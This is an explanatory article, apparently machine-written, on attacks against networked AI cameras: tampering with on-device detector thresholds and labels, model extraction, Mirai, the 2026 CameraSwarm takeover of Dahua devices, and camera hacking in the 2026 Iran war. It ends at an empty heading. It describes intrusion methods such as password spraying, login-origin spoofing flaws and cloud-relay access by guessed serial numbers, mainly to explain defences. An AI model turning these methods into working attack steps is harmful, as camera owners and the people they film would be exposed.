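# Cybersecurity of Networked AI Cameras: Firmware Tampering, Model Extraction and Hardening

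## What is inside an AI camera and where it can be attacked

A networked AI camera is a small computer with a lens that runs a neural network on its own chip to detect people, vehicles or license plates. It sends pictures and alerts to its owner over the internet, usually through its manufacturer. Households use these cameras as doorbells and baby monitors, while shops, police forces and cities use them to guard doors, read plates and watch traffic. ABI Research's market forecast *AI-Enabled Cameras Installed Base by Deployment Location* (2024) estimates that 809 million were in use in 2023 and projects 3.6 billion by 2030, with 81 percent of deployments running the AI on the camera itself by then.

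Running the neural network on the camera saves bandwidth, speeds up decisions and keeps more of the video local. It also moves the network from a data center to a product that anyone can buy and that may be mounted on an outside wall. Such a camera can fail at embedded security, which covers device software and keys, or at AI security, which covers attacks that fool or steal models. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, places devices of this kind where the two fields meet.

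### One frame, from sensor to phone

The Wyze Cam V3 Pro, an affordable home camera, is a useful example because *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), written for the security company HiddenLayer, traces its inner workings in detail. The camera's main chip turns the image sensor's readings into a frame. A main program, which controls nearly everything the camera does, copies the frame into memory that it shares with a second program. It writes a 20-byte header with the time and the image size in front of the image.

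The second program only does detection. It runs the on-device model, a trained neural network stored and run inside the camera, not on a server. The heavy arithmetic is done on the accelerator, the part of the camera's chip built to run neural networks quickly. Wyze's model detects five classes of object: person, vehicle, pet, package and face. For each object it finds, the detection program sends the main program a label and the coordinates of a box around the object. The model also gives each detection a confidence score, and the owner gets an alert about a person only if the score is above 0.5. The thresholds and class names are in two ordinary settings files next to the model.

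The camera then sends the alert to the vendor's cloud, which forwards it to the owner's phone. Live video is harder to deliver because a home router normally blocks connections from outside. Vendors usually solve this with a cloud relay, a server that connects a phone app to a camera behind a firewall. The camera keeps a connection to the vendor open, and the app reaches the camera through it. Remote viewing is much of the appeal of Wi-Fi cameras. Mager and Forte, who examined a Wansview model for the software company Elastic, note that the owner can watch a live stream from anywhere in the world.

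### What the memory chip holds, and in what order it runs

The camera keeps all of this software in flash storage, a memory chip that retains its contents when the power is off. The chip holds the firmware (the software that starts and runs the device), settings and models. Folkesson (2026), in *Rooting a VMC2040 security camera part 1*, took apart an Arlo camera and mapped its 128 MB flash chip. The table lists the chip's main areas in the order the camera uses them.

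| Area of the flash chip | What it holds | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| First loader | Code that loads the next stage | Yes |
| Vendor's loader | Public keys for checking signatures | Probably not |
| Bootloader | The small program that loads the operating system | Yes |
| Bootloader settings | Start-up parameters | No |
| Kernel | The core of the Linux operating system | Yes |
| Read-only file system | The camera's programs and default settings | Yes |
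| Writable area | Current settings and logs | No |

Cheaper cameras use the same layout on a smaller scale. *Flash Dump*, a hobbyist's notes on a Blurams camera, lists a bootloader, a kernel, a base system, the camera program and a writable settings area, all in about 8 MB. The Arlo chip has room for two copies each of the kernel and the file system. Part 2 of Folkesson's series dates one pair to 2025 and the other to 2023, and the bootloader can load the older pair if the newer one does not start.

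When the owner plugs the camera in, permanent code inside the main chip runs first and fetches the loaders from flash. These loaders start the bootloader, which checks the file system and the kernel and then starts the kernel. According to the logs in part 4 of the series, the camera's control program is up 2 seconds after the kernel starts, Wi-Fi connects between seconds 4 and 9, the program that exchanges messages with Arlo's cloud starts at second 20, and the camera is online at second 36.

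The "signed" column depends on two pieces of cryptography, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file or password that nobody can practically reverse to recover the original. The Arlo camera stores a hash of its administrator password instead of the password itself. A digital signature is a value made with a private key that lets anyone with the public key check who issued a file and that it is unchanged. Arlo signs its kernel with a private key that it keeps secret, and the bootloader checks the signature using a public key on the chip. If someone alters a single byte of the kernel, its hash changes and the check fails. Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it.

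Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For example, the update package that Arlo's server offers to its cameras is encrypted.

The file system is the last part of the Arlo camera's software that the signature checks cover. A fixed signature cannot cover the writable area, which holds more than 250 settings files, because its contents change during normal use. At start-up, the camera looks there for the settings files it needs and copies in defaults for any that are missing. One of the settings, documented in part 3, determines whether the camera's debug port accepts input. An attacker who can write to this area can therefore change that setting without forging a signature.

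Anyone may read a camera's public keys, but nobody should be able to replace them. A private key has to stay secret even from someone who has the camera in hand. Folkesson found that Arlo's private keys were protected by hardware. Recent Xiaomi cameras go further and have a separate security chip, the MJA1. Quarkslab's *Black box probing* had to study the chip from the outside because it has no public documentation.

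An AI camera can store models in more than one place. On the Wyze Cam V3 Pro, the working detector is a block of data inside a program library that the camera downloads from Wyze's server into a temporary folder. Tracey and colleagues found six other model files in the camera's flash chip, whose names suggest faces, vehicles and license plates. Nothing on the camera used these files, and it ran normally after the researchers deleted them.

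### Five ways in

The most direct way to attack a camera is through a service it exposes to the network, such as its settings web page or video stream. Most cameras stream over the Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), in which a login is optional. In 2026, two companies that sell security products measured how many cameras could be viewed without one. *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required* (Zukas, 2026) used a public index of internet-connected devices to count more than 3 million cameras and recorders reachable from the internet in May, of which 21,786 showed live video to anyone. Modat's *Internet-Exposed RTSP* (2026) reports a March scan that found 973,819 responding RTSP services in 210 countries and obtained a picture without a login from 8,074.

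The two totals measure different things. Modat looked only at RTSP, and many of the services it counted are media servers or other equipment. Some of its open streams also come from the same device, including 358 from a single address that is almost certainly one shop's recorder. Zukas also included feeds that reach a browser by other routes. Of the open feeds Zukas found, 9,746 used RTSP, which is fairly close to Modat's figure. The security firm Bitsight counted more than 40,000 open cameras in June 2025, but the methods differ so much that the lower 2026 numbers are weak evidence of improvement. Zukas tried no passwords, so the 21,786 excludes cameras that still accept a factory password, and the real exposure is larger. Exposure also varies widely between products, with 0.06 percent of Hikvision cameras open, compared with 27 percent of a class of budget recorders.

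A login page protects a camera only if the software behind it is sound. Three kinds of mistake recur in that software, and each publicly known case gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog of security flaws.

- An authentication bypass lets someone use a device without logging in. CISA's *Honeywell CCTV Products* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes one in four Honeywell products, CVE-2026-1670: a stranger could change the email address to which the camera sends password resets. It scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity, though CISA knew of no attacks that used it.
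- Command injection makes a device run an attacker's text as a system command. The setup routine of the Wyze Cam V3 Pro pasted the name of the owner's Wi-Fi network into such a command without checking it, so a network name could contain an instruction.
- A hard-coded credential is a password or key built into the firmware and often identical on every unit, so that whoever finds it in one camera can use it on the others. CIRCL's *Milesight Cameras Use of Hard-coded Credentials* (2026) records such a case in a range of AI cameras.

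Two advisories from April 2026 describe flaws in Milesight cameras. GCVE's *Milesight Cameras Use of Hard-coded Cryptographic Key* (2026) lists 82 affected products whose web certificates, the files that prove to a browser that it is talking to the right camera, came with default private keys. That flaw also scores 9.8. Tenable's *CVE-2026-32649* (2026) describes a command injection flaw in the cameras' web server, which scores a lower 6.8 because the attacker must already have a privileged login and needs a user to take some action.

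The three million reachable devices are a small part of the hundreds of millions installed. Most cameras sit behind a router, and for those the vendor's cloud and its relay are the more promising way in, since one break-in there can expose every customer's camera. Oesch and colleagues cite a 2021 breach at the camera company Verkada, where poor passwords and network controls gave intruders access to 150,000 live cameras. The relay and the app are equally suspect. *Reverse Engineering the Eufy Ecosystem* examined a doorbell, its base station and the vendor's own protocol for connecting devices, and found critical vulnerabilities that Eufy confirmed.

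Updates are a third route, because a camera installs software that arrives from elsewhere. The Arlo camera downloads a small file from the vendor's server that names the current firmware package, then downloads the package. Anyone able to replace that package could take over the camera, unless the camera checks the package's signature before installing it. An update server can also expose a camera's AI files. Wyze's server sent them to any client that supplied a firmware version and a product model, both of which were public. Tracey and colleagues downloaded the files for two camera models this way.

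Many cameras in shops and offices are not directly exposed to the internet. They send video to a recorder or a management program, and an attacker who controls it has access to all the connected cameras. Recorders are often less secure than the cameras. *Compromised DVRs and Finding Them in the Wild* (Jaffe, 2026) describes thousands of unpatched video recorders on the open internet, many still using their default passwords.

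The last way to attack a camera is to open it. Most cameras have a debug port, a few metal contacts left over from development, where the device prints its start-up messages and sometimes accepts commands. Arlo had disabled input on this port, so Folkesson removed the memory chip with a hot-air gun, soldered it to an adapter and read out its contents. According to Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-85083* (2026), the CareCam Pro's bootloader has a hard-coded credential that anyone with physical access can use to gain full control of the camera.

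Physical attacks matter even though burglars rarely tamper with a camera's hardware, because an attacker can buy and study another unit of the same model. evilsocket's *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025) recommends the cheapest camera to beginners in reverse engineering, because it comes with firmware to extract, network traffic to record and an app to take apart. The model it examines costs less than 20 euros. A flaw or shared key found on one unit may then be usable over the network against every other unit of that model.

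Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have. Attackers with the least access can only choose what the camera sees and observe how it responds. Others control software on the device, or physically hold it and can read its storage and measure its power use. The best equipped can open the chip itself in a laboratory. This order is rough, because holding a camera does not automatically give control over the protected part of its chip, and an attacker can cause some hardware faults using only software.

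### What the attacker is after

Attackers often want the camera's pictures. A live feed shows who lives in a house and when it is empty, or which racks in a server room the technicians open. Other attackers want the camera's computing power. In 2016, the Mirai botnet used hundreds of thousands of cameras and recorders to attack other people's systems. A camera can also give an attacker a path into the network around it, because it is on the same Wi-Fi as laptops and phones and stores the Wi-Fi password. The data exposed at Verkada included customers' Wi-Fi credentials.

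Attackers have two further aims that exist only because the camera contains a neural network. One is to alter what the camera detects. Tracey and colleagues first obtained root access (full control over a device's operating system) and then edited the detector's settings files. They could suppress detections by changing the confidence thresholds, and they swapped labels so that the camera reported a person as a package. This tampering is hard for an owner to notice because the video doesn't change.

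The other point of attack is the model. Model extraction means obtaining an exact or approximate copy of someone else's trained model. *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, does this by reconstructing the network from the compiled program on the device. A copy saves a competitor the cost of training and gives an attacker a model to test attacks on. Oesch and colleagues note that images designed to fool a stolen model tend to fool other models trained for the same task, so one extracted copy can put a whole fleet of cameras at risk.

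An attacker can alter a camera, which compromises integrity, or copy what is in it, which compromises confidentiality. The two attacks require different defenses, and vendors often have only one. Arlo signs its file system but leaves it unencrypted on the chip, so Folkesson could read all of the camera's programs but could not change them there. Encrypting the update package did not help, because the same software was readable in flash storage. In part 7 of the series, Folkesson still calls the camera secure enough, with no obvious remotely exploitable flaw, and suggests encrypting the file system as an extra hurdle. Even flawless encryption would not fix a weakness peculiar to AI devices, which is that a model can misread an image built to deceive it even if its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained neural network, stay secret.

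## Mass takeovers through weak passwords, from Mirai in 2016 to CameraSwarm in 2026

Two well-documented camera takeovers relied mainly on easily guessed passwords. In 2016, the Mirai program logged in to cameras, video recorders and routers with their factory passwords and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. In the summer of 2026, an attacker took over more than 14,000 cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua, mostly by guessing passwords. The 2026 attacker left records detailed enough to work out how many cameras were taken over by each method and roughly how many each protection would have saved.

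### Mirai

The main measurements of Mirai come from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), which tracked the botnet for seven months using traffic records, internet-wide scans, decoy devices and about a thousand copies of the malware.

Each infected device sent short connection requests to random internet addresses to find an open Telnet service, an old way of typing commands into a device remotely. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, picked at random from a list of 62. Many on the list were the factory logins of particular cameras, recorders and routers. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a server that collected them. A separate loader program then logged in, identified the device's processor type, and installed a matching version of Mirai.

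Each time an infected device found a target, it tried ten logins from a list of 62, which gave it about a 16 percent chance of trying any particular one. Missing the right login hardly mattered, because every infected device was scanning and another would soon try the same target. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 834 devices scanning within the first minute on August 1, 2016, and 64,500 infections within 20 hours. The botnet then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices for much of the autumn. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, so the earlier range is a better measure of how many devices Mirai could take over through factory passwords alone.

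After installing itself, Mirai deleted its own file and kept running in the device's memory under a random name. This made it harder to find, but switching a camera off and on removed it because nothing was left in flash storage to start it again.

But the restarted camera still had the same password and open Telnet service, and the scanning continued. The researchers monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and recorded 116.2 billion Mirai probes between August 2016 and February 2017, or about one probe per address every 12 minutes. At one chance in six per visit, Mirai would typically have reinfected a camera with a listed password in a little over an hour. This estimate is rough, since some probes looked for services other than Telnet and later variants used other password lists. Still, an owner who restarted the camera had little time to change the password.

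The number of cameras among the infected devices is uncertain, because Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the device behind only 31.5 percent of the responses they collected. Most of the identified responses came from cameras, recorders and routers. Dahua was among the makers they identified most often, with 36.4 percent of the responses from encrypted web pages. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that most Mirai devices consisted mainly of components from Xiongmai and a handful of other Chinese firms. Both findings can be right, since Antonakakis and colleagues identified devices by brand, while Krebs on Security reported who supplied the parts.

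Mirai's operators used the infected devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic so that real visitors cannot get through. A command server sent the devices a target address and a type of attack, and they all began sending traffic at once. In September 2016, they hit security journalist Brian Krebs's blog with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the French hosting company OVH reported a peak of about 1 terabit per second from 145,000 devices. That is about 7 megabits per second from each device, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream.

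The attack with the widest effects hit Dyn on October 21, 2016. Dyn ran part of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. People could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter because their computers could not look up those addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn in just under six hours. Most of the floods lasted around 25 seconds, but the last two lasted one hour and five hours. Only about 71 percent of the 107,000 IP addresses that attacked Dyn also appeared among the known Mirai scanners, so other machines may have taken part.

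The attacker probably did not mean to bring down those sites. The Dyn addresses on the target list belonged to PlayStation's name servers, and the same botnet was attacking other gaming services that day. Bursztein, who co-wrote the study, calls the outage collateral damage in a war between gamers. Mirai also began in gaming. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, two of Mirai's three creators ran a company that sold Minecraft servers protection against attacks, and they used the botnet to create demand for it.

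### Botnets in 2025 and 2026

Someone published Mirai's source code on a hacker forum at the end of September 2016, three weeks before the Dyn attack. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. By early 2025, the internet company Cloudflare ranked traffic from Mirai variants as the third most common kind of network-level denial-of-service attack.

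Mirai's current descendants are much larger than the original, though published counts combine cameras with routers and other devices. Censys tracks two of them, Aisuru and Kimwolf. Aisuru, first identified in 2024, takes over routers and video recorders, and its operators keep finding new firmware flaws to exploit. Kimwolf appeared in October 2025 and targets Android devices. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced a takedown of both botnets' control servers. Only 9 percent of Aisuru's known servers survived, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double what it had been before the takedown. Those reports come from a public database that accepts volunteer submissions, so they give only a rough idea of the increase.

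The network company Nokia, which took part in the takedown, found that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. Over the same period, the number of devices used in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Botnets that depend more on cameras can be far smaller. TechRadar's *Dangerous new botnet targets webcams, routers across the world* reports that Murdoc, a Mirai variant that infects AVTECH cameras and Huawei routers, had taken over more than 1,000 devices when the security company Qualys described it.

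Many cameras could still be recruited into botnets. In July 2026, Censys found more than 82,000 internet-facing hosts with a Wi-Fi camera running Boa, a web server program discontinued in 2005. These cameras are outdated but not necessarily infected. Their owners usually can't replace Boa, because it is part of the firmware and only the manufacturer can issue a new version.

### Operation CameraSwarm

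On July 23, 2026, the security company Hunt.io found a server whose owner had accidentally published its files to the internet. The 2,616 files included attack tools, logs, a command history and pictures from other people's cameras. Hunt.io's *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), published on August 18, uses these files to reconstruct how one operator took over 14,530 Dahua devices between June 17 and July 22.

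Confirmed cases with a known location were concentrated in Ukraine and Russia. The clearest breakdown covers about 1,900 cameras, a small part of the total, that the operator sorted into folders by location. About 1,660 were in folders marked for Ukraine and about 180 in folders marked for Russia. The largest batch of guessed passwords, on June 18, came mainly from home internet connections in Mexico and Vietnam, and the operator turned to Russia and its neighbors later that month.

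The operator had three ways in. Hunt.io's counts for them add up exactly to the total, which makes the shares easy to compute.

| Way in | What the operator needed | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | A camera exposed to the internet, with a password on the list | 12,324 | 84.8% |
| Authentication bypass | A camera without a 2021 firmware fix | 1,923 | 13.2% |
| Cloud relay | A serial number and, in most cases, no password | 283 | 1.9% |

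The figure for password guessing is a count of internet addresses, and several devices can use the same address. The logs contain 13,229 records of successful guesses, but using that number instead changes each share by less than one percentage point.

The operator scanned the internet for the port used by Dahua's management software and ran a password-guessing program against the addresses that answered. The program could attack up to 4,000 devices at once. Dahua cameras lock an account after five wrong passwords, but the program detected the lock and set the camera aside for a later attempt by another method.

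Password guessing failed on most cameras. On one evening, the operator ran the program three times against the same list of about 55,000 addresses. It got into none the first time, 0.044 percent the second, and 0.38 percent, or about 210 cameras, the third. Nine of the 24 runs in the logs got into none. But repeating a run takes almost no effort, and 12 productive runs yielded roughly 13,000 working logins.

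Some of the passwords on the operator's list were not factory defaults. In one batch of Ukrainian cameras, a password that appears in no dictionary worked on 11 devices at different addresses, and two others worked on ten each. Hunt.io suspects that a single installer gave many clients the same password, which would no longer protect any of them once it was on the list, however complex it was.

**Authentication bypass.** The operator also used two flaws in Dahua's login process that let an attacker get in by faking where a login request came from. With CVE-2021-33044, the firmware skipped the password check for requests labeled as coming from a certain kind of Dahua control keyboard. With CVE-2021-33045, it accepted requests labeled as coming from inside the camera without checking the connection's actual source. Either flaw gave the operator full administrator access in under a second.

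Dahua had offered a fix for both flaws since 2021, and IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) notes that US federal agencies had until September 2024 to install it. A 2017 US government advisory, now in CISA's archive, had warned of a different login flaw that let attackers obtain password hashes from some Dahua devices and use them to log in. A stolen hash should not be enough to log in, but these devices accepted it in place of the password.

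The operator created an extra account on each of the 1,923 bypassed cameras. This account survives a change of the administrator's password and, on most firmware versions, a factory reset, whereas a Mirai infection disappears when the device restarts. The tool could also read passwords that the camera had stored for connecting to a video recorder, which might give the operator access to the recorder.

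**The cloud relay.** Both methods above work on cameras that the attacker can reach directly from the internet. The relay also reaches cameras behind a firewall, because it uses the connection that each camera keeps open to Easy4IP, Dahua's cloud service for remote viewing through the owner's phone app.

The app gives the relay a serial number to identify the camera. It also presents a hard-coded credential that is identical in every Dahua app, so anyone who extracts it from one copy can pose as a genuine app. The cloud then issues a session token. The camera checks the token but not who is using it. It then connects to its own management service and sends the replies back through the relay, which gives a stranger access to the camera from inside the firewall.

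Serial numbers are poor secrets because they can be looked up or guessed. Many Dahua cameras register a public web name that contains their serial number, and the operator collected these names from a search index of internet-connected devices. An attacker can guess other serial numbers because those in the same product batch begin the same way, with only about a million possible endings. The operator's target list also includes cameras sold under the names Amcrest, Lorex, Annke and Swann, which use Dahua's cloud.

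Dahua reviewed parts of the research before publication. According to Hunt.io, the company's main point was that an attacker who reaches a camera through the relay still needs a valid login or an unpatched flaw to control it. That is true of the design, but according to a note in the operator's code, 89.4 percent of the live serial numbers allowed an open connection without a login.

The 89.4 percent refers only to serial numbers that the operator tried through the relay and found to be live. In the whole campaign, the relay accounts for 283 devices and guessed passwords account for 12,324. *Inside Operation CameraSwarm* (Paganini, 2026) mistakenly states that most of the 14,000 cameras needed no password, and Hunt.io's own report contains a similar sentence. One likely reason the relay yielded so few devices is that live serial numbers were hard to find. In the most promising batch, the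 operator's score was 0.0055, which would mean about one live camera in every 180 guesses.

### What the operator wanted

The operator seems to have cared about what the cameras could see. One program discarded pictures that were both dark and featureless, and another skipped regions where it was outside business hours. Hunt.io points out that scanning during the day might also have been a way to blend in with normal traffic. The guessing program posted each new login and its picture to a Telegram channel.

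Hunt.io concludes, with moderate confidence, that the tools were meant for handing access to someone else. Part of its case is that the operator saved the logins in a format that Dahua's management software can import, in batches of up to 255 devices. This is weak evidence, because the format would be just as convenient for an operator who kept the access.

The recovery codes are a stronger hint that access was for sale. Dahua lets owners who have forgotten their password reset it with a code, and the operator had a program that could compute valid codes from serial numbers alone. Anyone with a code can take over the camera through Dahua's cloud without the current password or the operator's help, so the codes are easy to pass on. But Hunt.io found no proof of a sale and names no buyer.

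There is also no proof that a government was behind it. The operator's versions of the tools contain Russian comments, but much of the code came from public projects by at least six other developers. The number of Ukrainian victims fits with espionage, since Russia has used hacked cameras in Kyiv to watch air defenses. But the operator also took over cameras in Russia and in countries far from the war.

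### The attacks reported in October 2026

Two months after Hunt.io's report, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned that attackers were getting into Dahua cameras and recorders through Easy4IP. According to *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) and *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (The Hacker News, 2026), the attackers guess serial numbers to find devices connected to the cloud, then try weak passwords or the same two flaws from 2021. They had changed settings and created their own accounts on some of the devices.

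This looks a lot like CameraSwarm, but Antoniuk writes that any connection remains unclear. CERT-UA did not say how many devices were affected, when the attacks took place or who carried them out.

The similar technique does not settle the question, because the tools are public and other groups use them. A week before its CameraSwarm report, Hunt.io described a different Russian-speaking operator who attacked 58 cameras with a purpose-built platform. It also links one of the two login flaws to a group aligned with Iran. Matching accounts left on the cameras, or matching attack servers, would be much better evidence. The October warning may also describe some of the summer's break-ins, discovered late.

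### What would have stopped it

The operator took over 84.8 percent of the devices by guessing passwords, and a different password on every camera would have blocked that method. It would have prevented somewhat fewer takeovers than that figure suggests, because the operator tried the authentication bypass when guessing failed, and this would have worked on some cameras that lacked the 2021 fix. In 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues called random factory passwords a first step and predicted that attackers would turn to software flaws.

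Unique factory passwords, which some laws now require, also don't help if an installer replaces them all with the same password. The installer's password in Ukraine would probably have passed a complexity test, but it failed because it was the same for many customers.

Bursztein also recommends limiting login attempts. By itself, this would have protected few of the cameras in CameraSwarm, since they already locked after five wrong passwords. A limit stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords on one camera, but CameraSwarm's operator tried only a few common passwords on each of many thousands of cameras, which a limit of five allows. Against Mirai, cutting the number of tries per visit from ten to five would have roughly doubled the time before reinfection, from a little over an hour to about two and a half hours.

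A limit on guesses is much more useful when the password is also unique. Five guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, even though the code is short.

Switching off the relay would have protected at least the 283 cameras that the operator reached by serial number, or 1.9 percent. It would have protected up to 15.2 percent if the operator also used the relay to reach the 1,923 bypassed cameras. Hunt.io treats the bypass tool as separate from the relay tools, but also reports that the bypass tool worked through batches of serial numbers and sent its traffic through a tunnel. Installing the 2021 fix would have closed the bypass on those 1,923 cameras however the operator reached them.

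These shares come from one campaign and probably understate the risk from the relay. The operator spent most of the five weeks on cameras directly exposed to the internet. Owners can remove that exposure by closing the management port to outside connections, which would have blocked the password guessing even on cameras with factory passwords. Closing the port would not have stopped attacks through the relay, which attackers use to reach the many cameras already behind a firewall.

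Dahua owners can turn off the relay in the network settings and lose only remote viewing through the cloud. But Mager and Forte found that the Wansview cameras they examined, like most Wi-Fi cameras, do not work at all without a connection to the vendor's cloud. The vendor has to protect those cameras, for example by giving each one a secret that is harder to guess than its serial number.

To clean up a camera after CameraSwarm, the owner has to delete the account that the operator added, replace every password stored on the device, and install new firmware to address the recovery codes. Dahua told Hunt.io that attackers can no longer generate valid codes after the update, and that codes already issued will expire over time.

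## Hacked street cameras in the Iran war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, Israeli jets killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes of a US-Israeli war on Iran. Anonymous officials quoted by several news organizations said Israel had prepared the attack partly by watching Tehran's traffic cameras. During the same war, hackers linked to Iran tried to get into cameras in Israel, the Gulf states, Cyprus and Lebanon. Russian military intelligence had been trying to watch the supply routes into Ukraine in a similar way since 2022.

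### What officials have said about Tehran

*Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (The News, 2026) reprints the first detailed account, by the Financial Times. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, and that the images were encrypted and sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One of them said one camera was especially useful because it showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers parked their own cars.

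Other news organizations found their own sources. The Associated Press report *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) cites an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. An Israeli official told CNN, in a report carried by ABC15, that the cameras had helped Israel map the city and people's movements. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), a senior Israeli defense official credits the cameras with locating Khamenei, though NPR had not confirmed the Financial Times account itself.

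These sources may overlap. The Associated Press account of the parked cars closely matches the earlier one, and the same person could have spoken to both outlets. Israeli officials may also have reasons to credit the cameras, since the story unsettles Iran's leaders and draws attention away from informants.

The evidence that outsiders could break into Tehran's cameras is stronger. Kang and Mednick describe a group that claimed in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. In September 2025, the Iranian lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian warned that all the cameras at the country's intersections were in Israel's hands.

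| Claim | Evidence made public |
|---|---|
| Hackers got into Tehran's cameras before 2026 | Leaked footage and data, and a named Iranian lawmaker |
| Israel had access to nearly all the traffic cameras for years | Anonymous sources |
| One camera showed where guards parked | Anonymous sources |
| Cameras helped confirm the meeting on February 28 | Anonymous sources |
| How Israel got in | None |

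The officials disagree about how much the cameras mattered. NPR's source makes them sound decisive, but the Financial Times describes them as one of hundreds of intelligence streams. Its two sources said hacked cameras and phone networks had provided information about the meeting, while the CIA had a more concrete source, a human informant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) adds that Israel had been monitoring the meetings of Khamenei's inner circle for much of the previous year. Israel probably learned a good deal about the leaders' routines from the cameras but relied on them less in the final decision to strike.

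### From footage to a pattern of life

According to the Financial Times, algorithms added the guards' addresses, working hours and routes to work to Israel's files, along with which officials they usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a record of someone's habits a "pattern of life".

Nobody has published the algorithms, but ordinary techniques could produce all of this. Software that reads license plates can find a guard's car across many cameras, and the times and places of the sightings reveal its route. Where the car is parked overnight suggests the guard's address. After a few weeks, its arrivals and departures show when the guard works. If the car keeps arriving shortly before the same official, the guard probably works for that official. Once the routine is known, exceptions stand out. For example, several guards arriving on their day off may mean an unannounced meeting.

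Israel also used social network analysis, which treats people as points and the contacts between them as lines. Someone with an unimpressive title may connect many important people, which makes them worth watching.

The volume of video used to be the main obstacle to using hacked cameras. Srivastava and Miller (2026) explain in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic, that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, such as for a face or a license plate. Tools that appeared around 2023 let an analyst type a description of what to find, such as two men handing over a bag. Iran had also hacked cameras in Israel, but made limited use of them because it could not analyze the constant flow of images.

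This analysis runs on the spies' own computers, so it works on footage from cameras without AI. An AI camera can save an intruder some of this work. In Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the security researcher Matt Brown describes cameras that send license plates and vehicle models along with the video. Some surveillance cameras also transmit numerical descriptions of faces, which a computer can use to identify people even when the picture is grainy.

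### How Israel got in

No public account names the flaw, the camera model or the computer through which Israel gained access. Srivastava and Miller report that Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's security service FSB, blamed software flaws in Tehran's video surveillance systems. He is one of the few named officials to discuss how Israel got in, but he gave no details, and his agency may know no more than newspapers have reported.

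Brown suspects that the cameras were on a private network, unreachable from the open internet. Entering such a network is harder than accessing the cameras inside, which often don't require a password. An intelligence agency could buy the same models and test them for unknown flaws in its own laboratory, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Paul Marrapese, another security researcher, told the Associated Press that one disloyal insider is enough to compromise a sealed network.

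If Israel really had access to nearly all the cameras, it more likely got in through a central server that collected their video than through thousands of separate break-ins. Israel also seems unlikely to have copied all the footage. Srivastava and Miller mention millions of hours from thousands of cameras. A thousand cameras running day and night produce almost 9 million hours in a year, so the figure fits selective recording better than a complete copy kept for years.

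Unless we know how Israel got in, we can't say which patch or password would have kept it out. But the pictures also had to leave the network, which would have been harder if the cameras and their servers could connect only to a short list of approved destinations, unless the intruders controlled one of those.

### Iran's interest in Israeli cameras

Several reports of Iranian camera hacking date from the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In *IP Cameras in Modern Warfare*, a talk for the Israeli security company Check Point, Shykevich (2026) reports a 1,200 percent increase in the targeting of Hikvision cameras in Israel but gives no starting number.

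AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced one case involving MuddyWater, a group that the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry. The group set up a server on May 13, 2025, and used it on June 17 to reach a hacked server that held live video from Jerusalem. Iran launched a missile attack on June 23. The same day, Israeli authorities warned that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its strikes, according to SecurityWeek.

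The best-known case is a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Iranian hackers had accessed it shortly before a missile hit the institute. There is no evidence that the footage helped aim the missile, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026). The camera could have been just as useful for assessing the damage afterward. A former Israeli official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) said the Iranians were trying to connect to cameras to see where their missiles had landed.

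NEWSru.co.il also reports that hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026. The directorate confirmed the figure, and specialists suspect a hostile country, but nobody has established who was responsible. One camera, on a poultry farm near the Lebanese border, had a view of Israeli security forces. The farmer noticed the break-in when the camera's app switched to Arabic. Iran's main language is Persian, so the switch fits an attacker in Lebanon at least as well as one in Iran.

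The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports that the directorate helped the farmer improve the camera's security and turn it away from the troops. Changing the angle is a useful precaution because it keeps the troops out of view even if someone hacks the camera again.

### What Check Point counted in 2026

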